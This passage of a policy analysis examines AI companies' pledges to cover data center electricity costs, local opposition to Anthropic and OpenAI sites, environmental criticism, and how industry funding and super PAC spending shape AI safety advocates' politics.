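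What a company owes also depends on the order in which data centers connect. In the Texas model, a quarter of the planned data centers raised the wholesale part of household costs by 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour. Half raised it by 0.71 cents, three quarters by 0.76 cents and all of them by 1.12 cents. A company in the second group to connect would owe for an increase of 0.04 cents, and a company in the last group for 0.36 cents, nine times as much for the same demand. If every group paid as though it had connected last, customers would receive more than they had lost. Part of this pattern comes from how the model treats the legal limit on prices, another choice the experts would have to make.

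Under the pledge, Anthropic makes the estimate with utilities and experts. It has not promised to publish the method or to let a regulator approve it. Utilities know their systems best, but they earn more when large customers connect, so they are not neutral. In PJM, Bowring's firm would be a more credible judge, since it already estimates how much data centers as a group add to capacity costs. Anthropic also has not explained how it would pay the customers affected by a price rise in PJM, who are spread across many utilities in 13 states.

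### How the other pledges differ

The companies made their pledges within two months of each other, under pressure from the White House. On January 12, 2026, President Trump wrote that technology companies must "pay their own way" and that Microsoft would soon make major changes, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026). Microsoft published its pledge the next day, and OpenAI followed on January 20.

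The White House was already discussing a draft agreement with large technology companies when Anthropic made its own promise, Plautz (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*. Lawmakers were also considering binding rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction* mentions Senator Chris Van Hollen's plan to make AI companies pay for grid expansion.

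Seven companies signed the White House pledge on March 4: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that almost 200 more signers joined in July, including utilities and nearly every Republican governor. By late November the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page listed more than 300 organizations, including several of Anthropic's suppliers but not Anthropic itself.

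| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | January 13 | January 20 | February 11 | March 4 |
| Grid upgrades | Pays for them, partly through higher rates | Funds them, on terms that vary by site | Pays 100% of those needed to connect | Companies pay for all of them |
| New power | Contracts for it in advance | Funds it at some sites | "Will work to" match its needs | Companies build, bring or buy it |
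| Higher market prices | General promise to prevent them | General promise to prevent them | Estimates and covers them until new plants run | General promise to prevent them |
| Power ordered but not used | No specific promise | No specific promise | No specific promise | Companies pay for it |
| Sites covered | Those it builds, owns and operates | Stargate sites | Those developed for Anthropic | Signers' data centers |

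Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) says it would be unfair and politically unrealistic to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity when technology companies are so profitable. Microsoft will ask regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. This is a practical step, because a company cannot set its own electricity rate.

OpenAI gives the most detail about specific sites. According to its *Stargate Community* (2026), its partners in Wisconsin will pay for all the power infrastructure through a special rate, and a partner in Texas plans to build most of the supply for a campus in Milam County. In Michigan, however, the utility will serve the campus from existing plants, and the project will pay for a new battery. A battery helps at peak times but generates no electricity, so the existing plants will have to run more. OpenAI expects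 no effect on other customers' rates there, but its plan includes no payment if those rates do rise.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits companies that sign it to pay for power and equipment built for them even if they never use it. This protects customers if a data center closes early or demand for AI falls. Anthropic's pledge lacks this commitment but is better on market prices, so the ideal pledge would combine the two.

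#### Enforcement

None of the pledges includes a penalty. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), which Trump issued in March, declares the pledge national policy but leaves companies to negotiate their rates "voluntarily". The governors promised to carry it out "to the greatest extent possible". In *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, the law firm Perkins Coie describes the approach as relying on the industry's own commitments instead of new legal requirements.

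Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, argues that the White House pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states and their utility commissions control the rates. In partial response, the White House has recruited governors and utilities, but a utility's signature does not change rates either. A promise becomes enforceable when a company and a utility put it in a contract or a rate that the state commission approves. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued such commitments from large customers, including minimum bills and long contracts. The federal permitting law of December 3 also requires large data centers to pay infrastructure costs, which should make promises about grid upgrades less important, but promises about market prices remain voluntary.

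Bowring says companies cannot meet the White House pledge in PJM under current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction at the same price. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. That would mostly help with new data centers. The effect of existing ones would remain, according to an earlier analysis by his firm that the American Public Power Association reported.

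PJM has proposed a special auction to fill its capacity shortfall, but it told federal regulators that the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next regular auction, planned for December, until it removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

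### What companies have paid by late 2026

There is little evidence so far that the pledges have lowered anyone's bill. At the end of October, Anthropic's commitments page listed no payments, no estimate of a price effect and no method for making one, although the company had promised updates. The lack of figures doesn't prove that Anthropic has paid nothing, because its first Fluidstack sites were due to open only in 2026 and payments for grid upgrades would be part of ordinary electricity bills that outsiders do not see. Nobody outside the company and its utilities can currently check whether it is keeping the pledge.

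The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists agreements between utilities and companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta, though most of the results it reports are projections. In Indiana, the utility NiSource expects its arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent company to return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. In Mississippi, Entergy estimates the benefits of its agreement with Amazon at roughly $2 billion. None of the listed agreements involves Anthropic.

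These contracts matter more than the pledge because utilities can enforce them. However, the savings depend on the data centers using and paying for as much power as the utilities expect, and the White House does not show that the companies would have refused the same terms without the pledge. An independent check would also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, in order to compare customers' bills with what they would have paid.

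### Objections that lower bills would not settle

Protecting electricity bills can make local air pollution worse, because the simplest way for a developer to avoid raising other people's electricity prices is to generate its own power, usually from gas. In the Texas model, allowing gas plants next to the data centers reduced the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. The White House's list of successes includes a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, that runs entirely on its own gas plant and batteries.

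On water, Anthropic promises efficient cooling but sets no target. Microsoft aims to improve the water efficiency of its data centers by 40 percent by 2030 and will publish water use for each region where it has data centers. OpenAI cites the mayor of Abilene, who said its site there will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. If that is right, water use for cooling is a minor problem at that site, though the figure does not cover water used by power plants elsewhere.

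Anthropic's pledge doesn't mention noise or the loss of farmland. Anthropic offers to address environmental impacts in general, but gives residents no way to decide whether it has done enough, and paying toward electric bills doesn't make a data center quieter. A pledge about bills also doesn't address the concerns of people who object to AI itself. If it works as intended, it removes an obstacle to building more data centers, which they want to prevent.

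## How data center opponents respond to safety-focused companies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reputations for safety have gained them little support among people who live near their data centers. Those residents mostly raise the same objections as neighbors of other data centers, and a Michigan township rejected a project before OpenAI announced its involvement. The reputation matters more to opponents who campaign nationally. Environmental groups hold it against Anthropic, and supporters of a national moratorium quote the companies' own warnings against them. Some critics of corporate power think the talk of safety is mostly advertising.

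### Environmental groups and the promise of responsibility

Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, published *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* on November 9, 2026, soon after the press reported Anthropic's purchase of gas generators. The group wrote that Anthropic now had a bigger air pollution footprint than Musk's xAI. Its president, Lori Lodes, said that Anthropic "cannot claim to be the responsible alternative" while it follows Musk's example.

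The group based this on its own tracker, in which Anthropic scored 59 out of 100 in July and xAI scored 6. According to the sustainability news site Trellis, half of a company's score depends on how many of its data centers use on-site gas generators or plan to. The other half depends on how much carbon dioxide the local grids emit per megawatt-hour, on a scale from 200 pounds (cleanest) to 1,000. The tracker covers both planned and operating data centers.

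A score of this kind is a poor guide to which company pollutes more today. A company with only a few sites can fall a long way because of one or two plans, and the score's two factors exclude soot and smog-forming gases, which cause much of the harm to people living nearby. That harm also depends on the engines, their exhaust controls and how close the nearest homes are. Lodes said Anthropic had been one of the cleaner companies when the tracking began, but it ranked fifth of eight in the July scores.

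Her demand for information has a stronger basis than the ranking. She wants to know what the generators will put into the air and how Anthropic will protect people's health. Anthropic declined to comment on the purchase, and on its policy page it promises cleaner power only in general terms.

Ketan Joshi, a climate writer who used to work in the wind industry, criticized Anthropic's SpaceX deal in May. Much of his complaint is about Anthropic's admirers. Earlier in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT because OpenAI seemed willing to work with the Department of War, and often urged them to subscribe to Anthropic's Claude instead. Joshi thinks those new customers probably added to the shortage of computing power that led Anthropic to use Musk's data centers in Memphis. He writes that most of the gas turbines at the second Memphis site have no permits, that Musk's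 company added more than 500 MW of them within weeks, and that work has stopped on a water recycling plant Musk had promised the city.

Joshi also criticizes Anthropic because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Meta, it publishes no formal account of its energy use and emissions. The criticism is fair, and Anthropic could easily answer it by publishing the figures. He also seems to misread Anthropic's July 2025 report. He writes that it urged the government to set a target for a minimum amount of new gas power, but its "notional targets" appear to be dates for finishing each step of a gas project, and the dates for solar were earlier.

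Both critics apply a broad promise to an issue the company did not mainly have in mind. Anthropic's special commitment is to preventing catastrophes caused by AI, and it has not presented itself as a leader on climate. But its legal purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, which is general enough for other people to decide what it includes. Lodes did this when she said there was no "public benefit" in asking communities to accept air pollution in exchange for computing power. The comparison with Musk also works as a headline only because readers expect better of Anthropic.

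Campaigners treat other companies' claims the same way. Greenpeace calls Google and Microsoft "purported climate leaders" and argues that their actions show otherwise. It also points out that technology companies have promised to cover their energy costs but not to protect communities from health effects.

Anthropic's reputation for safety has sharpened criticism from environmental groups. Using clean power would probably soften that criticism more than any safety policy would. In a June poll by Climate Power, which has an interest in the result, voters were far more likely to favor data centers that promised to use clean energy than those using coal or gas.

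### Critics of corporate power

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), computer security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders reject the question of which company is safer. They sympathize with local opponents but think the companies can tolerate losing many of their proposed sites, and may even prefer a fight over sites to one over how AI should be used in schools, medicine and offices.

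Schneier and Sanders base their argument partly on the money involved. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers in 2026, only half the size of the enterprise software market, and AI companies hope to capture the value of entire industries. Winning a zoning vote does not change that ambition. Schneier and Sanders want opponents to organize against concentrated wealth instead, through taxes on AI computing, state regulation, public financing of elections, and AI systems under public control. They also suggest that demand for data centers may spike only briefly if people start running smaller models on their own devices. Anthropic is betting on lasting demand by signing 20-year leases.

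Some data center opponents see the safety dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI as a distraction that is "more marketing than principled concern about safety". Political groups linked to the two companies have funded opposite sides in elections, but in the opponents' view both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. OpenAI's allies, they say, present safety as American dominance under slow federal oversight, while Anthropic presents it as stricter regulation, which suits a company that markets itself as ethical and compliant.

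If this were right, Anthropic would support rules that cost it little and improve its image, and would avoid costly ones. Its record on regulation that other developers resisted is mixed:

- **California's SB 1047 (2024)** would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments that weakened its enforcement, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. He vetoed the bill.
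- **California's SB 53 (2025)** requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The law cost Anthropic little, because it already published a safety policy.
- **A ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025)** came before Congress with the White House's support. Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, while OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws.

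The second case fits the marketing explanation well. The first fits less well, because SB 1047 would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits even after the amendments. The third is the hardest to explain as marketing, because it put Anthropic at odds with an administration whose help it wanted with permits and power. Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because, without a legal requirement, competition would push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. "Mostly marketing" seems too strong, although each position also helped Anthropic's image.

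Schneier and Sanders are more convincing when they call the companies "fundamentally on the same side politically", at least on data centers. Both companies asked the government for faster permits and far more electric power. Their dispute does not help a resident who opposes a data center next door, because neither company proposes to build less.

Even so, the companies' motives do not justify Schneier and Sanders's advice to ignore the argument about safety. SB 53 binds Anthropic whatever its reasons for supporting the law. Schneier and Sanders also want states to regulate AI, so they will sometimes need the votes of legislators whom Anthropic is trying to persuade too.

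### Residents near Anthropic and OpenAI sites

Schneier and Sanders cite the OpenAI campus in Saline Township, Michigan, as proof that a rich developer can overcome a local vote. The township has about 3,000 residents, and in September 2025 its board refused to rezone farmland for the project. Residents had objected mainly to the loss of farmland, the likely noise, and the likely effects on wells and electricity rates. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and construction went ahead.

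OpenAI did not announce its part in the project until the end of October, after the vote and the settlement, so its reputation cannot explain why the township said no. OpenAI's later promises for the site concerned power and bills, the kinds of issues residents had complained about.

In Queensland, Australia, the developer Zerra DC wants to build a campus with a planned computing load of 1.44 GW and Anthropic as its main tenant. Reuters' *Anthropic's Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026) reports that 595 of 598 public submissions about the project opposed it or asked for a delay until the developers had met certain environmental requirements. Two submissions supported the project and one was neutral.

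When Anthropic was named as the project's tenant on September 15, the project had received only five objections in a month. Nearly all the rest arrived over the next eight weeks, before submissions closed on November 11, raising the monthly rate about sixtyfold.

Other factors may explain the opposition to the project at least as well as Anthropic's name does. A petition against the data center, which now has almost 25,000 signatures, had started in August. People often wait until a deadline is near to make a submission. A famous tenant also brings news coverage, and Amazon or Meta might have had the same effect without any reputation for safety. Only about a third of the submissions came from people living within 200 km of the site, which suggests that the publicity reached well beyond the district.

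Opponents gave familiar reasons: water, electricity demand and prices, noise, damage to roads from construction traffic, and pressure on housing. Two days after Anthropic's name became public, AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026) had already described farmers' fears about water and energy. *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust* (Whiteman, 2026) describes a visit to the site, behind a cattle feedlot, on the day of the first rain in months. None of the main objections Reuters lists is about dangerous AI.

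Anthropic did not offer its safety work as a reason to accept the project. According to a later version of the Reuters report, it declined to comment on the submissions, while Zerra said they showed that people wanted a greater say and promised to report on the changes people had requested. On November 27 Queensland's deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, ordered a 60-day pause. AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which Zerra and Anthropic welcomed his decision and spoke of "skilled, long-term careers" for local people. A residents' group, Western Downs Says Pause, also welcomed it. Its spokeswoman, Angela Prenzler, complained that no level of government had a law to deal with the effects of such a project.

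The pause moves the decision on the A$32 billion campus into 2027, according to *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026). Opponents elsewhere in Australia had been more successful against companies with no reputation for AI safety. Reuters reports that Goodman Group scrapped a data center in Sydney in September after a public backlash, and NextDC delayed one in Melbourne.

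Anthropic has had an easier time with Australia's national government. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, Ayres and Charlton welcomed the company's promise to follow the government's expectations for data centers, and the project received federal environmental approval in late November. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but a government that wants investment has reason to be friendly to any large AI company.

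#### New York, Texas and Kentucky

Neighbors of Anthropic's sites in the United States judge the company partly by the developers it rents from, whatever they think of its work on AI safety. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is the likely user of a building in Somerset, New York, that the developer TeraWulf has leased to Fluidstack. TeraWulf also mines cryptocurrency there, and Inside Climate News' *A Data Center Could Be Coming to an Upstate New York Town* reports that residents have long complained about the noise. TeraWulf says it has chosen "ultra-low noise" coolers for a new site elsewhere in the region.

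*Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports that TeraWulf's Kentucky campus had also met with pushback by the time Anthropic signed its 20-year lease there. *Neighbors to Kentucky hyperscale data centers demand transparency* (Goodman, 2026) found that people around the state wanted more answers from developers and their own officials. At one information meeting in Carroll County, residents had to show identification to get in, and the organizers kept out journalists who lived elsewhere.

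In Texas, Cleanview lists a 168 MW site for Fluidstack and Anthropic, also developed by TeraWulf, on 120 acres at Abernathy in Hale County. The project does not seem to have caused a fight on the scale of Saline or Queensland, though that may reflect Texas law more than residents' views. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that when people in Angelina County objected to an unrelated data center, County Judge Keith Wright told them that he shared their concerns but that the county had no power to stop any type of development.

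Anthropic defends its Texas and New York sites mainly by citing jobs and national competitiveness. It expects its $50 billion investment to create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones, or one permanent job for about every $62 million. This ratio helps explain why opponents are unimpressed. Schneier and Sanders similarly complain that data centers in general take local resources and offer very few jobs in return.

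### Stated reasons and actual motives

These disputes are fairly good evidence of what people say against data centers, but weaker evidence of why they oppose them. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a study in which 90 percent of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, with water and power the main concerns. But people who speak at meetings usually care more about the issue than their neighbors do, and most of them are against something.

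Planning rules also influence which objections people write. A council can usually refuse a project because of water, traffic or noise, but not because the tenant might build a dangerous AI system, so someone who is afraid of AI has a good reason to write about traffic instead. Schneier and Sanders suspect that for some people, opposing a data center feels like the only practical way to express anger about AI. Some opponents do object to AI openly. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) shows a July demonstration in Frederick, Maryland, against artificial intelligence itself.

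Planning rules don't affect poll answers, yet worry about AI still ranks near the bottom of the reasons opponents give Gallup. Most of them are therefore unlikely to be hiding a fear of AI. The poll doesn't show whether the company's name matters, because Gallup asked about AI data centers in general.

Researchers could test that with a survey that describes the same data center to everyone but tells some people that the tenant is Anthropic, others that it is Meta, and others nothing about the tenant. Any difference in opposition between the groups would come from the name. With about 1,350 people in each group, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. To separate the effect of a safety focus from the effect of being well known, the survey would also have to describe an unknown company as safety-focused to some people and not to others. Until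 someone does this, the most reasonable guess is that a safety reputation has little effect on residents, since their objections differ so little between companies' sites.

### Politicians and plaintiffs who quote the companies

Most politicians who oppose or delay data centers don't cite the dangers of AI. When Bleijie explained the pause in Queensland, he talked about power prices, water, people's backyards and control over data. Not mentioning AI's dangers is probably good politics. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes an opposition that cuts across parties and produces unexpected alliances, and *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reports that some experts wonder how long it can last. A politician who depends on such an alliance has little reason to add an argument that some of its members may not accept.

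Supporters of the federal moratorium bill cite AI executives' own warnings about the technology, so they do not have to prove the danger themselves. In late 2025, as he began to call for a moratorium, Senator Sanders repeatedly quoted Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Supporters use the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed, in the same way.

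The companies and the bill's supporters agree on that premise but disagree about what follows from it. The companies' usual answer, that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, is strong against a county's moratorium, because a rival can build in the next county. It is weaker against the federal bill, which would stop all American developers at the same time. The remaining objection, that development would move to China or other countries, is serious, and Anthropic's plans for Queensland show that even American companies could do some of their building abroad.

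On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

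Such warnings help a plaintiff because courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, and a company that has publicly described a risk can hardly claim it did not know. But a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must generally have lost money or property because of the practice, so the groups will have to show a more concrete loss than a possible future catastrophe. The groups are also asking a state court to stop an entire line of research, which judges are likely to see as a decision for legislators.

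The suit includes Meta, which makes no special claim to safety, so saying less about the dangers does not protect a company from this kind of case. Still, if the court gives the quotations much weight, company lawyers will probably advise executives against making more such statements, and the public would then learn less about what developers expect their systems to do.

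## What the companies' position does to safety advocates outside them

Safety advocates' closeness to Anthropic has hurt them, mostly because of election spending. In two congressional primaries in 2026, candidates treated a pro-regulation group that Anthropic helps fund as just another part of the AI industry. The companies' requests for power plants and faster permits have done less visible harm, and advocates barely mention those requests when they argue with each other about data centers.

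The companies' support for rapid energy and data center expansion could hurt outside safety advocates. Data center opponents may come to see "AI safety" as a company brand. Advocates who rely on companies for money, staff or access to models may hold back criticism. Those who oppose construction may lose a company's help in passing laws, while those who support it or say nothing may lose the trust of local groups.

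### Anthropic's money and Public First Action

Public First Action campaigns for AI regulation and supports candidates who favor it. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Carson had earlier co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy nonprofit, Roll Call (2026) reports. Public First Action works with three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One supports Democrats, one Republicans and one both.

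On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First, which said that month that it had raised $50 million in all. Anthropic had therefore supplied about 40 percent. By the end of June, the total had passed $80 million with no further money from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic's share had fallen to about a quarter. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, which would have brought its share back to about 40 percent if nobody else had given in between.

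In July Anthropic also said that the group could not use either donation to influence an election. Its February announcement had not mentioned this condition, and the press understood the gift as support for candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The condition probably makes little practical difference, because money for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network.

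Public First Action says very little about data centers. When Anthropic announced its first donation, it listed four priorities that it shared with the group:

- transparency from the developers of the most powerful models
- a federal framework for AI, with no override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks

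Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) lists children's safety, jobs, national security and whistleblowers among the topics in the group's questionnaire for candidates. It does not list data centers among them.

Carson has used the national moratorium as a warning of what Congress may get if it refuses moderate rules, without endorsing or attacking it. When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in March, Carson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by betting on such limited regulation, because "plan B is Bernie at the moment." Before he founded the group, Carson (2025) described AI's demand for power as a challenge in *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, and estimated that American AI data centers might soon need 500 TWh a year, the output of 75 reactors like the one at Three Mile Island.

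There is no sign that Anthropic's money bought support for data centers. The group may have stayed silent for Anthropic's sake, but it also had good reason to avoid the issue because it backs candidates in both parties, and data centers divide the politicians in each.

### Other financial and personal ties

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. By 2025 he had reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, which reduces his personal financial interest in the company, but his philanthropy still gains if the stake rises in value. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founding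 engineer of Skype who funds many safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

Anthropic's staff may soon matter more than any of these people. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some early employees have promised shares to charity. Those shares have had a market price since Anthropic went public in November 2026, and part of the money will probably go to safety groups. If a national moratorium cut the share price by 10 percent, donations in shares would be worth about 10 percent less. A group that hopes for such gifts therefore has a financial reason to soften its criticism of data centers, even if no one at Anthropic asks it to.

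Some groups also depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. METR does not campaign about data centers, so it has had little occasion to find out whether a developer would punish it for doing so.

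The ties extend to some journalists who cover the debate. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The journalist who wrote Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* is engaged to an Anthropic employee. Both disclose these ties.

These ties are less worrying because, in the best-documented cases, they do not predict what advocates say. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter asking all developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Tallinn signed it, although the pause would have hurt his investment.

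Humans First, which now campaigns against data centers, began as a nonpartisan movement for AI safety. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two staff members of the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it start-up money. The center, a research and advocacy group, had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024. In April 2026, Humans First became a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 riot at the Capitol. It held a national day of protest in July and planned a bus tour for September.

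Money that traces back partly to an Anthropic investor helped start a group that fights the construction Anthropic wants. This is good evidence that funders do not control every group they support. It is weaker evidence that they would knowingly fund such a campaign, because the center made the loan before Humans First began campaigning against data centers.

Some groups avoid the problem by taking no company money. Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued in November to halt frontier AI development, does not accept corporate donations. A progressive political committee pays for the AI Pact, a pledge for candidates, and an organizer says that no technology company or AI safety group funds it directly. The organizer's mention of safety groups suggests that advocates now see a need to deny taking money from them too.

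### "AI safety" as a company brand

The Democratic primary in North Carolina's Fourth District is the clearest case of a safety group losing data center opponents' trust. A developer wanted to build a data center near Apex, and more than 335 residents signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose it and to refuse money from AI super PACs, with no exception for those that favor regulation.

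One candidate, Nida Allam, supported both the residents and Sanders's moratorium. The incumbent, Valerie Foushee, opposed a federal ban. The Nation (2026) reports that Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee in the last week of the race. None of the advertisements mentioned AI. Allam lost the race. The article's writer works with a group that backed her.

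Allam's campaign described the committee as Anthropic's own. In Nida for Congress' *Nida Allam Rallies with Apex Organizers to Say No to 'AI Tax'* (2026), she said that companies were so anxious to clean up their image that they had intervened in the race. Dayen (2026), writing in The American Prospect, also called it "Anthropic's super PAC" and noted that Foushee was a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI. Her role on the commission is a more likely reason for the committee's support than her view of a data center ban, but people in Apex saw a company's allies spending heavily against the candidate on their side. According to WHQR (2026), nobody knew which company would use the data center, and the developer withdrew the plan after residents pushed back.

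In New York's Twelfth District, pro-safety groups spent $19 million backing Alex Bores, a state legislator who favored AI regulation, while the OpenAI-linked Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). A tracker by Citation Needed shows that Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million of the pro-safety money. Micah Lasher beat Bores in June and told "the two big AI companies" that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher had an obvious reason to say this, since pro-safety groups had spent $19 million to defeat him, but he plainly did not think their money deserved different treatment from the other side's.

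Other observers also group the two networks together. Molly White, a technology industry researcher, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development." A reader wrote to Transformer that progressives they knew had liked Bores while OpenAI's side attacked him, but became neutral once Anthropic's side began spending money to support him. One reader's acquaintances are weak evidence, but the account fits what happened in both races.

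There is also evidence that the damage is limited. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time Bores lost, and none of it came from Anthropic. The critics above are politicians, political staff and writers, who follow campaign finance closely. Sanders has sought out Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger of extinction from AI, neither of whom speaks for a company. Opponents who distrust company money evidently still listen to safety arguments from people without such funding.

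The ties also draw criticism from the right. An adviser to Innovation Council Action, which supports faster AI development, called Humans First hypocritical for attacking "Big AI" with money that came indirectly from Moskovitz. Progressives suspect safety advocates of helping Anthropic, and the industry's allies suspect them of running a fake grassroots campaign. Advocates can't satisfy both groups by changing what they say about data centers, but finding other donors could weaken both accusations.

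### Help from companies on legislation

An advocate who opposes data centers could lose valuable support from Anthropic. That support includes the $40 million, the company's endorsement of California's SB 53, and its opposition to a ban on state AI laws. When it announced its July donation, Anthropic went further and said governments should be able to verify developers' safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Few companies ask for rules that could stop their own products, and legislators find it easier to regulate an industry when part of it agrees.

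It is much less certain that Anthropic would withdraw this help over data centers. No developer is publicly known to have dropped an advocate or a bill for that reason. Anthropic supports model regulation partly because it would bind competitors, and that reason would still apply if the same advocates opposed a data center in Ohio. A group whose budget depends on Anthropic has more reason to be cautious. Public First Action would have to shrink if it lost 40 percent of its income, and its leaders can see that without an explicit threat.

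OpenAI has less to offer safety advocates. Its president helps fund the network that opposes most of what they want, so advocates who fight the company's data centers currently have little help from it to lose.

### What advocates say to each other

Safety advocates have argued about data centers since Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, but they rarely mention the companies' position on energy. They disagree about whether a moratorium would slow AI, whether data center opponents would remain allies, and how an alliance with those opponents would affect the advocates' credibility.

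#### A junior partner in someone else's coalition

*AI populism's safety problem*, an April 2026 Transformer article by its editor, Shakeel Hashim, argues that people worried about catastrophe are a "very junior partner" among AI's opponents. Drawing on the policy writer Anton Leicht, Hashim argues that environmental and labor groups will win whenever the coalition has to make a trade-off, because they have larger constituencies. As evidence, he cites the launch of the bill, where Sanders spoke at length about extinction while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. He expects Ocasio-Cortez to inherit leadership of the left's populists and doubts that the concern about extinction will survive the change.

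He thinks populism may be the only route to serious regulation, because a careful technical law with real force looks even less likely to pass. He therefore does not conclude that advocates should stay away from it. Companies come up in his argument only in Shakir's remark about coziness.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht is more hostile, calling a pause "bad policy and worse politics." In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects to the bill's design. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on pre-release review of AI products, job losses, electricity rates, local vetoes, subsidies and union labor. She argues that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She adds that data centers are easy to move. When Singapore paused construction from 2019 to 2022, companies built elsewhere in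 the region. She would have Congress protect whistleblowers and fund a safety institute with the power to evaluate models.

A reader makes a good case for the other side in a reply to Purser. The reader argues that the bill will not pass, so its main effect is to bring groups together, and that people who worry about bills or jobs may take the danger of AI more seriously when they hear it from someone who takes their own concerns seriously. The reader compares this to the movement for building more housing, which unites developers, free-market libertarians and socialists who otherwise dislike each other. The comparison is helpful, but those groups all want more homes. A resident who wants a data center moved to the next county and an advocate who wants it never built will stop agreeing if the developer offers to move it.

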